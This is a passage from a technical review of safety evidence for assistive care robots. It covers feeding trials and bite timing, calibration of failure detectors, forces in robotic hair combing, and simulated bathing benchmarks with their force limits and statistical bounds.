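FEAST's trials took place in the homes of two care recipients, both co-authors of the study. Over six meals, one of which was only a protein shake, the robot delivered 70 of 76 bites. Researchers stepped in 18 times, mostly because of a network fault and a damaged marker on the mug's handle.

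The individual failures are more informative than the total. After some failed transfers, the robot did not detect that the food was still on the fork and went back to the plate for more. Users got around this by telling it to spear an empty spot. In another case, the software mistook a user's lean towards the cup for the nod that ends a drink, and the arm pulled the cup away too soon. In both cases the robot misjudged what the person had done, and a force limit would probably not have caught either error.

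FEAST also lets users change its behaviour in plain language. A language model translates a request such as "Feed me as fast as you can" into new settings, and ordinary code rejects any value outside a range the researchers set in advance. When one user asked to end each sip with a button, the model applied the change to the fork and the wiper too. The range check keeps such mistakes within limits the researchers consider safe, but the fastest allowed speed may be too fast for someone who has to eat slowly.

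In the home trial by Nanavati and colleagues, one person ate ten meals over five days. The team concluded that unexpected events will happen, and that users can overcome them if they can choose how much of the task to control. Most of the evidence from homes comes from a few people who helped develop the robots. Restaurants are harder still, and *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes them as largely unexplored.

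### Timing the next bite

The timing of bites affects safety as well as comfort, because offering a bite before the person has swallowed the last one increases the risk of choking. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) uses the eater's behaviour to time each bite. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat pick up head movements, chewing and talking. From each second of data, a small neural network predicts the time until the next bite. The arm advances while the predicted time is below a threshold the user can choose, and stops when it is above.

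The predictions are rough, with an average error of 2.8 seconds for people left out of the training data, compared with 3.3 seconds for always guessing the average. Even so, 13 of 15 participants without motor impairments preferred the behaviour overall to a fixed interval or to opening their mouth as a signal. Two people with motor impairments then tried it at home with the FEAST arm, and both found the timing appropriate. One chose the most cautious setting and the other the most assertive.

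Before the home trial, the team changed the timing system so that once the arm is within 5 centimetres of the mouth, it completes the motion whatever the network predicts. They did this because earlier participants had opened their mouths in anticipation as the food arrived, which made the arm stop. The change also means that, within that distance, coughing or starting to speak no longer pauses the arm through the timing system. At 5 centimetres a second, this last stretch would take one second, during which the user would have to rely on FEAST's other safeguards, which remain active.

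The network was also not designed to detect swallowing problems. Its training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, and the labels recorded when the robot reached the mouth, not whether the person had swallowed. The throat microphone picks up swallowing, so it might help detect an unfinished swallow, but someone would have to build that detector and test it with people who have swallowing disorders.

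### Choosing an alarm threshold

A runtime monitor checks the robot's behavior while it works and raises an alarm or stops it when it detects a problem. The Georgia Tech monitor combined sound, force, touch, joint and camera signals, and stopped the arm when they differed too much from those of normal runs. A neural network then sorted the problem into one of 12 common types. The threshold for stopping was hard to set, because the robot keeps stopping for no reason if it is too low and the monitor misses real failures if it is too high.

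Engineers can set the threshold with conformal prediction, the method that sized the predicted regions in the camera-based version of the SARA shield. This requires successful runs that were not used to train the detector. Suppose the detector scores how unusual each moment of a bite looks, and an engineer records the highest score from each of 99 successful bites. To let at most 5% of successful bites raise an alarm, the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores.

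If the next successful bite comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Real detectors often use a threshold that varies during the task, because scores may normally rise at moments such as when a spoon meets the lips. The threshold at each moment is the average score of the successful runs at that moment, plus a margin calibrated in much the same way.

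The method works with any detector and any distribution of scores. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot policies, explains the method's one condition, exchangeability. The calibration runs and the later runs must come from the same pool, so that their order carries no information. A lower false-alarm rate requires more calibration runs. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean four or five false alarms a day for someone who takes 90 bites a day. To reduce the rate to one in a thousand, the engineer needs at least 999 successful bites, which is about 11 days of meals.

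The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. Engineers have to test a detector on failures to find out how many it misses.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the detector is used with people unlike those it was calibrated on. A detector calibrated on steady eaters may flag every good bite by someone with a tremor, and the false alarms would continue until somebody turned the sensitivity down. Missing a real failure is more dangerous, and it can happen when a fork hurts a person who is too weak to push back or turn away, because the sensors may register very little.

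An engineer can recalibrate the detector on the new user's own successful bites. This restores the limit on false alarms for that user but still does not limit missed failures. Deciding which bites were successful also needs care, because if the user aspirates without anyone noticing, the bite goes into the calibration set as an example of normal eating.

### How well current detectors work

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for policies trained by imitation learning. It learns only from successful runs, which makes it attractive for feeding because it would be unethical to collect examples of forks hurting people. In its best version, a network learns to transform the robot's observations from successful runs into values that resemble random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to land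 farther from zero, so the detector uses the squared distance from zero as its failure score.

The team tested FAIL-Detect in simulation and on a real robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. In simulation, its best balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not. If 5% of successes raised false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures. That could be useful for folding towels, but a feeding robot could not rely on it as its main protection.

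Unfamiliar conditions do not always lead to failure. In one test, the team trained the robot only with white and grey towels and then gave it a green one, and the robot could still succeed. At a meal, a new lamp or a brightly coloured bib might similarly raise the score without causing a failure.

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Wan and colleagues explain that successful and failed runs produce different patterns of activity in the policy's network, and that some of these patterns carry over to new tasks. A small second network turns the activity into a failure score. The threshold for that score comes from tasks the detector has already seen, so the limit on false alarms may not hold for new ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) has the same weakness because its threshold also comes from successful runs of familiar tasks, although its tests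 measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to address this weakness by keeping detection reliable when conditions change after calibration.

An alarm also has to come early enough to help. One policy in the *FailureSpot* tests predicted 50 actions at a time and carried out five before predicting again. A detector that relies on the policy's internal activity gets no new data between predictions. If the robot carried out 10 actions a second, a fork moving at 5 centimetres a second would travel 2.5 centimetres in that time.

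Wan and colleagues conclude that there is "no free checker". Across the methods they reviewed, the less computation a check needs and the earlier and more often it gives a result, the less that result reveals about whether the robot did its task properly. Scores from the policy's own network need the least computation, but they measure how familiar a situation looks to the policy, so they can miss a failure that looks familiar. Formal checks such as the SARA shield offer stronger guarantees, provided that the measured positions and physical assumptions are right.

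The survey also found that, in benchmarks that score safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. FEAST's 70 successful bites out of 76 therefore do not measure its safety. A detector's calibration holds while the policy stays fixed. It weakens if engineers train the policy against the detector, and it can weaken after other updates that change how the robot moves. Nanavati and colleagues' food-spearing rule keeps learning during use, so a monitor for it would need regular recalibration.

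Wan and colleagues ask developers to report false alarms and missed failures separately, with the number of labelled runs used to calculate each. For feeding, this requires examples of failed bites. An instrumented dummy head could produce collisions and close its jaw at the wrong moment. Volunteers could imitate spasms, as they did in the earlier mouth-contact study by Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues. Neither method can substitute for real choking or aspiration. Until someone has tested a sensor that detects choking and aspiration with the people at risk, anyone with a swallowing disorder who is fed by a robot needs a person close enough to notice and help.

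## Robotic hair care and forces on the scalp

A comb both pushes and pulls on the body, whereas a fork or spoon mainly pushes. Each strand of hair transmits the pull to its root in the scalp, which the hair hides from the camera. Strands also tangle and hold tension, so the force can build up and then release suddenly. The comb also moves within a few centimetres of the eyes and ears.

### Why a pressing limit does not cover pulling

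The pain limits described earlier come from pressing or striking the skin. A pressing load spreads over the area of the tool, whereas a pull is divided among the hairs the tool has caught. If a comb pulls with 5 N and 500 hairs share the load evenly, each root bears 0.01 N. If a knot has caught only ten hairs, each root bears 0.5 N, but a force sensor at the robot's wrist gives the same reading in both cases. *The biomechanics of splitting hairs* (2024) reports that snapping a single hair takes about 1 N, and that the hair would come out by the root first. A 10 N pull on those ten hairs could therefore tear them out, although 10 N is well below the ISO force limits for pressing on the face.

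In *Mechanical Pain Evoked by Single Hair Pulling Relies on Aβ-fiber Conduction*, Bouchatta, Brodzki and colleagues pulled single hairs on volunteers and found that this causes a distinct pain. It starts at low force and depends on a protein called PIEZO2, which the pain of pressing does not require. Science News reported in *Hair pulling prompts one of the fastest known pain signals* that a hair pull was about ten times as painful as a pinprick in laboratory tests. There is no reason to expect a pressing threshold to convert into a pulling one.

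Bouchatta and colleagues also found that hair-pull pain comes with an urge to move, so a person whose hair is caught may jerk their head and pull harder on the snag. They found that patients who had lost the relevant nerve fibres did not feel the pulls as painful, so robot designers cannot rely on every user to complain.

Tangles determine when the force peaks. *Combing a double helix* (Plumb-Reyes, Charles and Mahadevan, 2021) describes an experiment in which a single stiff tine is driven down between two elastic filaments twisted together while a testing machine records the force. The force rose as the filaments wound tighter ahead of the tine, levelled off, peaked when the tine jammed, and dropped when it broke through. The tine never jammed in loosely wound filaments. When a robot combs a person's hair, the drop in force is a hazard as well as the peak, because the arm can lurch.

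Combing hair can take little force. *Enzyme-Assisted Ultrasonic Extraction of a Polysaccharide-Rich Extract from Abelmoschus manihot (L.) Root* (2026) tested a hair-care ingredient and found that combing wet hair samples took 1.58 N before treatment and 1.18 N after it. Robots working on tangled wigs have reached forces several times as high.

### Brushing and combing wigs

In *Detangling hair using feedback-driven robotic brushing*, Hughes, Plumb-Reyes and colleagues (2021) mounted a soft-bristled brush on a load cell that measures the force along the stroke ten times a second. The system uses very little learning. Software estimates how curly the hair is from a photograph, then picks a starting height from a curve fitted to tests on wigs. The robot brushes straight hair with long strokes and curly hair with short strokes near the tips, where tangles can slide off the free end before they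 jam.

The safety measure is a stop at 10 N. The team chose this figure by brushing hair with an instrumented brush and noting the force at which it began to hurt. After a stop, the next stroke starts lower down:

next stroke length = current stroke length × (10 N / peak force)

If the force of a brush stroke peaks at 12.5 N, the adaptive method makes the next stroke 80% as long. On curly wigs, a simpler method that lengthened the stroke by a third each time produced forces far above 10 N. The adaptive method's peak forces were similar to those of a person brushing the same wigs, but the comparison included only one person.

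This is the only system in this section that stops based on measured pull, but its 10 N limit applies to the whole brush, not to the pull on a single lock. Ten readings a second may also be too few. A brush moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 5 millimetres between readings. If the arm has the stiff setting used earlier and the knot does not give, the force can rise by 10 N before the next reading. Hughes and colleagues found that speed had little effect on the peak force, but they tested only slow strokes. They did not test the robot on people, and they say such trials are necessary to judge pain.

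In *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System*, Dennler, Shin and colleagues (2021) used a lightweight arm with an ordinary wide-toothed comb. A neural network finds the hair in the camera image, and ordinary code plots a path that follows the direction of the strands. The user picks the starting point and approves a preview of the motion. The arm then follows the path under position control, with no limit on force.

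The force stayed below 15 N on three teased wigs, and most strokes peaked below 5 N. Dennler and colleagues estimated these forces from the effort at the arm's joints and smoothed the plotted curves over nine readings, or almost a second. If the quoted peaks come from the smoothed curves, a brief snag could have pulled harder than reported. They compare their values with peaks of 7 N for shaving and 14 N for wiping a cheek, but those tasks mostly press or rub on skin, so the comparison is of little use for judging forces on hair roots.

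Because of the pandemic, the team showed videos to 30 people online instead of having them try the robot. In 15 of the 90 written responses, viewers said the robot seemed to use too much force, often because the mannequin's head moved. In six they called it gentle, and in six they raised safety concerns. Some worried that the robot would not detect how hard it was pulling on a knot, which is true under pure position control. The team suggests a controller that also enforces a force limit, which the user could choose.

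### A soft hand on people's heads

MOE-Hair replaces the comb with two silicone fingers, each 10.5 centimetres long. Motors bend the fingers by pulling on tendons inside them. In *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care*, Yoo, Dennler and colleagues (2025) first compared this hand with a rigid gripper on a mannequin head mounted on a force sensor. Each hand moved a set distance into a wig, grasped some hair and lifted it. The team measured the amount of hair by the circumference of the grasped bundle.

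| Depth into the hair | Peak force, rigid gripper | Peak force, soft hand | Hair grasped, rigid | Hair grasped, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1.11 N | 1.09 N | 4.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 4 mm | 3.38 N | 1.38 N | 20.0 mm | 18.7 mm |
| 6 mm | 7.67 N | 1.98 N | 25.0 mm | 22.5 mm |

Between 4 and 6 millimetres, each extra millimetre added about 2.1 N of force with the rigid gripper but 0.3 N with the soft hand. An error in a policy's estimate of the scalp's position would therefore do much less harm with the soft hand. At 6 millimetres, the soft hand grasped 10% less hair, perhaps because its fingers bent and let some strands slip out as it rose.

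The learned part of MOE-Hair is a neural network that estimates the size and direction of the force about ten times a second, using a depth image of the bent fingers and the current in their motors. On three wigs, its typical error during finger combing was 0.11 to 0.16 N. The controller uses the estimate to keep the contact force near 2 N, which is a target rather than a limit that triggers a stop. The two safety measures are therefore this feedback and the hand's softness.

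Twelve people aged 20 to 27, without visual or mobility limitations, let the robot pat their heads, comb their hair with its fingers and grasp their hair. Yoo and colleagues describe this as the first user study of a robot arm touching and handling people's hair. Each person tried the full system and a version that relied on vision alone. Participants rated the full system as more effective in all three tasks. They rated it as significantly more comfortable only for grasping, and its use of force as significantly more appropriate only for finger combing. When they compared the two versions directly, though, they preferred the full system's use of force in every task.

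All 12 said they generally felt safe, though one said the robot seemed to be "kind of pushing my head". These results are encouraging for a first trial, but both versions used the soft hand, so comparing them tests the value of force feedback, not softness. The evidence that softness itself reduces force comes from the mannequin. The grasping task also involved little pulling, since the fingers held the hair for three seconds before letting go.

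### Learning how hair moves and where it touches

Other recent systems use more learning. *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (Zhao, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) describes DYMO-Hair, a system that uses a neural network to predict how a stroke will change a hairstyle. The network represents hair as a grid of cells about 5 millimetres wide, and records whether each cell contains hair and which way the strands run. It learned from about 10,000 simulated changes to ten hairstyles. A planner uses the network to test many possible strokes, picks those that should bring the hair closest to a goal, has the robot carry out a few, and plans again from new images. The user can set the goal with a reference hairstyle or a request such as "make my hair neat and tidy".

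In simulation, DYMO-Hair's success rate was 42 percentage points higher than that of an earlier rule-based system. DYMO-Hair also styled seven real wigs without further training, and 58 people rated its simulated results online, but it did not comb anyone's hair.

The network predicts the shape of the hair, and the planner scores strokes by shape alone, without considering force. This matters for safety because a gentle stroke and a painful one rank equally if they leave the hair in the same place. In tests on wigs, contact around the ear sometimes kept a stroke from working as planned, so the robot planned another. That is sensible for styling, but if a snag kept the hair from moving, another stroke could tighten the snag.

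Zhao and colleagues describe only one hardware protection for the head, a soft tip on a rigid, 3D-printed rod. They acknowledge that nothing keeps the tool away from the eyes and that the system must know the mannequin's head position in advance. They also do not expect the model to work on tightly curly or coily hair, which was absent from the training data. Work by Hughes and colleagues suggests that pulling forces are highest on curly hair, so people whose hair was missing from the training data may also face the greatest hazard.

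TacHair adds touch. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TacHair*, trained a small vision-language-action model by imitation learning to stroke hair from the crown to the back of the head. A camera behind a soft gel pad records the marks that hair leaves on the pad. A second network divides the pad into 20 bands and estimates the chance that hair is touching each one. If the centre of contact drifts sideways, a third network adds a correction to the policy's command:

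a = S(a_policy + Δa)

Here a_policy is the set of joint positions the policy proposes, Δa is the correction, and S applies joint limits, smoothing and a cap on movement. The correction has its own cap and is zero while the hair stays near the centre of the pad.

The team ran 525 trials on five fixed model heads with three kinds of hair. Corrections raised the share of trials with adequate contact from 59.4% to 88.0%, and the share that also completed the stroke from 42.9% to 62.3%. Contact got worse in one of the 15 combinations of head and hair, which involved the smallest head. This suggests that corrections that help on average can make contact worse for a particular user.

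This study counts contact as good when the hair touches the middle of the pad, however hard the robot presses or pulls. Hu and colleagues say that their measures do not represent physical force or comfort. The joint limits and smoothing restrict how the arm moves, but an arm can pull painfully while moving very little. The corrections are also slow. Of 401 attempts, 145 re-centred the hair within eight seconds, and those typically took more than four. This is fast enough to improve a stroke but not to respond to a jerk of the head. Restoring contact could even be harmful during a snag, when the robot should let go of the hair.

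### What softness can and cannot guarantee

A soft hand is attractive because it reduces the force of a mistaken push without computation, whether the mistake comes from the policy, the camera or a person who moves. But if the arm keeps advancing, the fingers fold over and the hard mount behind them reaches the head, so the system still needs a cap on position error or a force stop.

The safety case is weaker for pulling. MOE-Hair's fingers bend easily sideways, but the tendons inside them probably stretch very little, so the hand may be much stiffer when it pulls along the length of a finger. Loose strands can slip out of a soft grip, which limits the pull, but a knot wrapped around a finger can't slip free. Long hair might also catch in the exposed motor cables, which two participants disliked.

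Softness can also delay the detection of a snag. Suppose the hand were as stiff in pulling as in the pressing test, and moved at 5 centimetres a second with a lock of hair caught. With the soft hand, the force would reach 5 N after 17 millimetres, which would take a third of a second, long enough for three sensor readings. With the rigid gripper, it would reach 5 N after just over 2 millimetres, which would take a twentieth of a second and might fall between two readings. The extra time favours softness on balance, but a robot that looks for a sudden rise in force would detect the snag later, and at 5 N the soft hand would store about seven times as much energy, which it would release when the knot gave way.

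The better protection against pulling is to hold the comb with a magnet or clip that releases at a few newtons, like the breakaway fork holder described earlier. This would limit the total pull whatever the policy did, and a comb left hanging in someone's hair is much less dangerous than a fork tip left in a mouth. The release force would have to be high enough for ordinary combing, so very curly hair might need shorter strokes rather than a stronger clip. A small lock of hair could still bear the whole load, so the robot would also need a sensor that detects tangles early.

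### Testing for snags and sudden movements

A useful test would need a head that can measure pulling. The sensor beneath MOE-Hair's mannequin measures the total load on the head, so a downward press and an upward pull can partly cancel out. Engineers could instead attach small patches of hair to separate force sensors. The tangles would also have to be repeatable. Hughes and colleagues turned their wigs upside down and shook them for 10 to 15 seconds before each test. This is a reasonable start, but a safety test also needs tight knots of known size in straight, curly and coily hair, both wet and dry.

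For each snag, the test should record the peak pull on every patch of scalp, the number of hairs torn out, how long the robot takes to slacken the hair, and how far the tool jumps if the knot breaks free. As with a caught sleeve, the robot has to slacken the hair as well as stop, by moving the comb back towards the roots or releasing it, without pushing it into the scalp.

The head should also move. A motor could jerk it when the pull passes a set level, to imitate the urge to move that Bouchatta and colleagues observed. The motor could also turn the head towards the tool as well as away from it. MOE-Hair's head tracker updates 12.5 times a second, so a head moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 2.4 centimetres between updates. That could be enough to bring an eye to where the robot expected hair. Sensors at the eyes and ears would show whether the tool touched them, and the test should count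 any contact with an eye, however gentle, as a failure.

Researchers need to measure the force at which pulling hair starts to hurt before anyone can set a pass/fail limit for it. The tests need to cover locks of different sizes and include older people with thin hair or fragile scalps. The single-hair experiments offer a method, but a comb catches many hairs at once, and the pain may not simply add up across hairs.

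## Robot-assisted bathing and what a test of a policy can show

Washing someone in bed brings a robot into contact with more of the body than feeding them or combing their hair does. The robot slides a cloth over skin that may tear easily, and part of its arm may rest on the person. Most trials on people are small, and the participants are mostly healthy. *SkinGrip* (2024) describes 96 trials with 12 able-bodied adults whose average age was 27. *RABBIT* (2024) describes a robot that washed 12 people, only one of whom had a mobility limitation. Simulation allows many more trials, but their value depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one.

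### A simulated body that yields

He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, present a standard set of simulated bathing tests. The simulated patient lies face up on a nursing bed and has a skeleton of rigid bones. Soft shells represent the tissue of the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. The joints are passive, so a push on the forearm can bend the elbow. Virtual springs and dampers tie each shell to the bone beneath it:

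f = Kφ + Dφ̇

Here φ is how far the shell has shifted from its anchor points on the bone, φ̇ is how fast that shift is changing, and K and D are the stiffness and damping. When the robot presses on a shell, the shell dents and pulls on the bone, which may move the limb. A policy that presses too hard therefore changes the posture of the person it is washing, as it would in reality.

To set the softness of the simulated tissue, the team had a real robot arm push on the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin and recorded the force at each depth. They repeated the pushes in simulation and adjusted the tissue until the force curves matched. They used the forearm's values for the upper arm without checking them there. They did not measure how the manikin's surface springs back after a push, although a scrubbing robot returns to the same spot repeatedly. The calibration also matches the simulated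 body to a manikin, which may be stiffer or softer than an older person's arm.

Policies receive only camera images, depth data and what software can infer from them, plus the position of the robot's own hand. Only the scoring program receives the contact forces and exact joint angles. This rule keeps policies from using information that no real robot would have, but it also withholds force readings, which many care robots get from a sensor. A force stop like those on the feeding robots might have cut short some of the most forceful runs.

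### Completing the task and doing it safely

The seven tasks are touching and scrubbing the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, and pushing the forearm. Each method was tested 20 times on each task, for 140 runs per method. A run passed the safety check if the robot completed the task on the correct body part and the force never exceeded 35 N on the arm or 21 N on the abdomen.

The first method is a state machine, a program that works through fixed stages. It locates the body part in a single image, a script generates several possible motions, and a language model picks the one that fits the instruction. The program does not update the body part's location once the robot starts moving. The second method, VoxPoser, uses language and vision models to mark which regions of space the robot's hand should move toward or avoid, then plans a path through them. The third method, pi-0.5, is a vision-language-action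 model. The team used a public version trained on other tasks with the same type of robot arm, and did not train it on bathing.

| Method | Completed the task | Also passed the safety check | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 102 of 140 (72.9%) | 79 (56.4%) | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser | 39 of 140 (27.9%) | 39 (27.9%) | 1.5 N |
| pi-0.5 | 1 of 140 (0.7%) | 0 | 15.4 N, always on the wrong body part |

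The state machine was on the correct body part in every run it completed, so its entire drop comes from excessive force. It exceeded the force limit in 23 successful runs and 13 failed ones.

VoxPoser applied low forces, but its movements were often too weak to complete the task. On the forearm, it touched the right place in 57 of 60 runs but completed the task in only 20. A score based on force alone would rank VoxPoser first despite these failures, and a robot that never touched the person would score even better.

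The pi-0.5 model touched the person in 30 runs, each time in the wrong place. One of those runs was its only success, so the ordinary scoring rule accepted a run on the wrong body part. He and colleagues treat this as a test of how well the model transfers to an unfamiliar setting, so it provides little evidence about what the same model could do after training on bathing. It is still a good reason not to put an untuned general-purpose model beside a patient.

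The safety check does not cover the person's joints. The team recorded joint positions separately, and in the median push a joint was a tiny fraction of a degree past its limit with all three methods. The joint may have been there from the start, since VoxPoser barely pushed and had almost the same result. But a run that forced a stiff elbow could pass the check if the force stayed below 35 N.

*RCareWorld* (2022) already included a simulated bathing task in which a robot wipes an upper arm and succeeds only if its force stays below a threshold. The newer benchmark adds the calibrated tissue and the camera-only rule. It covers one scenario with a narrow range of arm positions, and none of the three methods tested had learned to bathe anyone. He et al. say their evaluation is meant to characterise the benchmark, not to estimate failure rates across a population.

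### Where comfort limits come from

The limits of 35 N and 21 N are 35% of the pain-onset limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed for sustained pressing. He and colleagues cite an earlier bathing system that also scaled those limits down. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, set a comfort limit for each body region with the formula

f_max = γ × f_pain × S

Here f_pain is the pain-onset limit, γ is 0.7, and S comes from a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft home-helper robot and marked which of 37 body regions it could touch. S is the number of times they chose a region, divided by the number of times they chose the most popular one. If the forearm were the most popular, its limit would be 70 N. If respondents chose the abdomen a third as often, its limit would be 14 N.

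Survey respondents reported where they would accept touch, not how much force they would accept, so their answers don't show that a region chosen half as often should receive half the force. The formula lowers the limits for private regions, which seems sensible, but the limit for the region chosen most often rests on the factor of 0.7 alone.

Madan and colleagues start from these limits and adjust them to each user. Their robot has touch sensors along its arm because an arm that reaches across someone may press on the stomach and shoulder at once. Easing one contact can increase the load on another, so the controller ranks its goals. It meets the first goal, then uses any remaining freedom of movement to meet the next, and so on. If that freedom runs out, the force at the lowest-ranked contacts can stay above the limits. The comfort limits are therefore targets, and the robot would still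 need a separate force stop.

The robot learns the ranking from complaints. When a user says "my stomach hurts a bit", it lowers the limit for the abdomen slightly, withdraws, and sets up a digital copy of the scene. There it tries out different rankings. To fill each place in a ranking, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

θᵀz + α√(zᵀA⁻¹z)

The vector z describes the current forces, the position error and the places already filled. The first term is the predicted reward, which is lower when forces exceed their limits or when the ranking neglects the body part the user complained about. The second term, weighted by α, is larger in situations the program has rarely encountered, so the program also explores. It explores in simulation, so the user does not feel the effects of bad rankings. The learning pauses averaged 52 seconds at first and fell to about 30 as the estimates improved.

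Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system, keeping still while it wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven preferred it to a version that gave priority to whichever contact was furthest above its limit. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 4.82 with the learned ranking and 4.65 with the simpler rule, and perceived safety averaged 4.65 and 4.59. The differences are small, and the published results of this trial are ratings rather than contact forces. The method also needs a user who can feel the contact and report it.

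### What justifies 0.7 or 0.35

Neither factor has a derivation. Madan and colleagues call 0.7 a conservative base fraction, and He and colleagues call 0.35 a representative conservative value rather than a calibrated one. The table uses the statistical model of Behrens and colleagues to work out what each factor would mean for their factory group, which is 70% men, and for a group of women. It leaves out the survey ratio, which would lower some of the limits at 0.7.

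| Body region | Limit at 0.7 | Share who feel pain (70% men / all women) | Limit at 0.35 | Share who feel pain (70% men / all women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 70 N | 44% / 60% | 35 N | 5% / 10% |
| Upper arm | 70 N | 51% / 71% | 35 N | 11% / 22% |
| Abdomen | 42 N | 60% / 83% | 21 N | 17% / 38% |

A limit at which about half the group feels pain is hard to call a comfort limit, even though the figures for women are rough and a large sponge should hurt less than the small disc used in the pain tests at the same force. The factor of 0.35 is much better, but it protects the forearm far more than the abdomen. Basing each limit on a low percentile, as suggested earlier, would protect all regions equally. For the abdomen, a limit at which 5% of people may feel pain would be about 13 N for the factory group and 9 N for women.

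The choice of factor also changes the benchmark's results. The share of the state machine's runs that pass the safety check rises from 35.0% with a factor of 0.20 to 56.4% with 0.35 and 71.4% with 0.7. A factor of 0.7 would have removed only two of the state machine's 102 successes. VoxPoser stays at 27.9% with all three factors, so the ranking of the methods does not change.

### How hard people press when they wash someone

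Limits could instead be based on the force that washing needs. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), a robot wiped people's arms and legs with a wet cloth. It applied less than 6 N on average, with a force threshold of 20 N.

Nursing researchers measure pressure instead of force. Konya, Nishiya and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum wiping pressure and number of wipes that can remove dirt*, recommend at least three wipes at 10 to 20 mmHg (the unit used for blood pressure). In their tests on 50 healthy adults, three wipes with a disposable towel at only 5 to 10 mmHg removed at least 80% of artificial dirt. About 5% of the 101 nurses whose technique they measured pressed unusually hard or wiped unusually often. Ten of the 101 had seen skin problems during bed baths, including peeling and tears.

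Konya and colleagues also cite a trial with older patients in which three wipes at 23 to 25 mmHg weakened the skin's protective barrier compared with wiping at 12 to 14 mmHg. None of the pressures caused discomfort, so a comfort limit may fail to protect fragile skin. A robot could also damage the skin while staying within the benchmark's 35 N limit for the arm. A cloth that touches 50 square centimetres of skin reaches 25 mmHg at about 17 N and about 53 mmHg at 35 N.

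The gentler range has better support, from a study of the relevant population. In *Effects of bed baths with weak wiping pressure*, Shishido and Yano (2026) studied 27 hospital patients with heart disease, whose average age was 83. A researcher washed their forearms and lower legs at 10 to 20 mmHg, and the next day the skin barrier showed no lasting damage. The study covered a single wash by hand and excluded people with skin disease, so daily washing by a robot would need its own trial. Even so, a pressure limit of 20 mmHg has more evidence behind it than either scaling factor.

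*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) records how clinicians move and press during a wash. Three clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure pads each and washed six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31, producing 128 recordings. When the clinicians washed gently, the readings were often below 0.04 N, the smallest force the glove could detect. If that threshold applies to each pad, a whole hand could press with up to 2.6 N without the glove detecting it. The gloves also cannot measure sideways rubbing, although friction is a leading cause of skin tears.

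When clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand supporting the body, not the hand wiping it. A single force limit therefore suits neither task. Holding up a 3.5-kilogram arm takes about 34 N, almost as much as the benchmark allows, while wiping takes far less. The people being washed also moved a great deal, both by choice and in response to the washing, whereas the benchmark's patient moves only when pushed.

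The team then had a robot with a soft hand repeat a back wash on a mannequin at one-twentieth of the original speed. When the robot replayed the recorded motion, it pressed much harder than the clinician had. Feedback from a pressure glove on the robot's hand reduced this but created a new hazard. If a finger curled under the hand, the controller could keep pushing to reach a pressure that the finger could not produce, so the team added a time limit. Lakshmipathy and colleagues say the system is not ready for people, mainly because no existing method tracks a moving body quickly enough.

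### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact bounds for 20 and 50 runs, and the other bounds come from the same formula.

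| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A policy that stayed within the force limits in all 140 benchmark runs could still exceed them in up to 2.1% of runs. If a bath takes 50 strokes and each stroke counts as a run, that rate would mean about one excessive stroke per bath. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one every 200 baths. He and colleagues give an upper bound of 2.7% for zero in 140 because they use a two-sided interval, but a safety claim needs only the upper bound.

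The same 140 runs are plenty for ranking methods that perform as differently as these three, but comparing methods that perform more similarly takes more runs. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates that telling a policy with a 60% success rate from one with 70% takes about 354 trials of each.

At two minutes a run, 30,000 runs would take 1,000 hours. That many runs can be done in a simulator, but the result would limit the failure rate only in the simulator, which has the same errors in modelling contact and human behaviour as simulated dressing. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact form of this calculation to decide whether a learned policy is fit for use. The engineer has to choose an acceptable failure rate and a level of confidence separately,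 because more confidence in a high failure rate does not make a robot safer.

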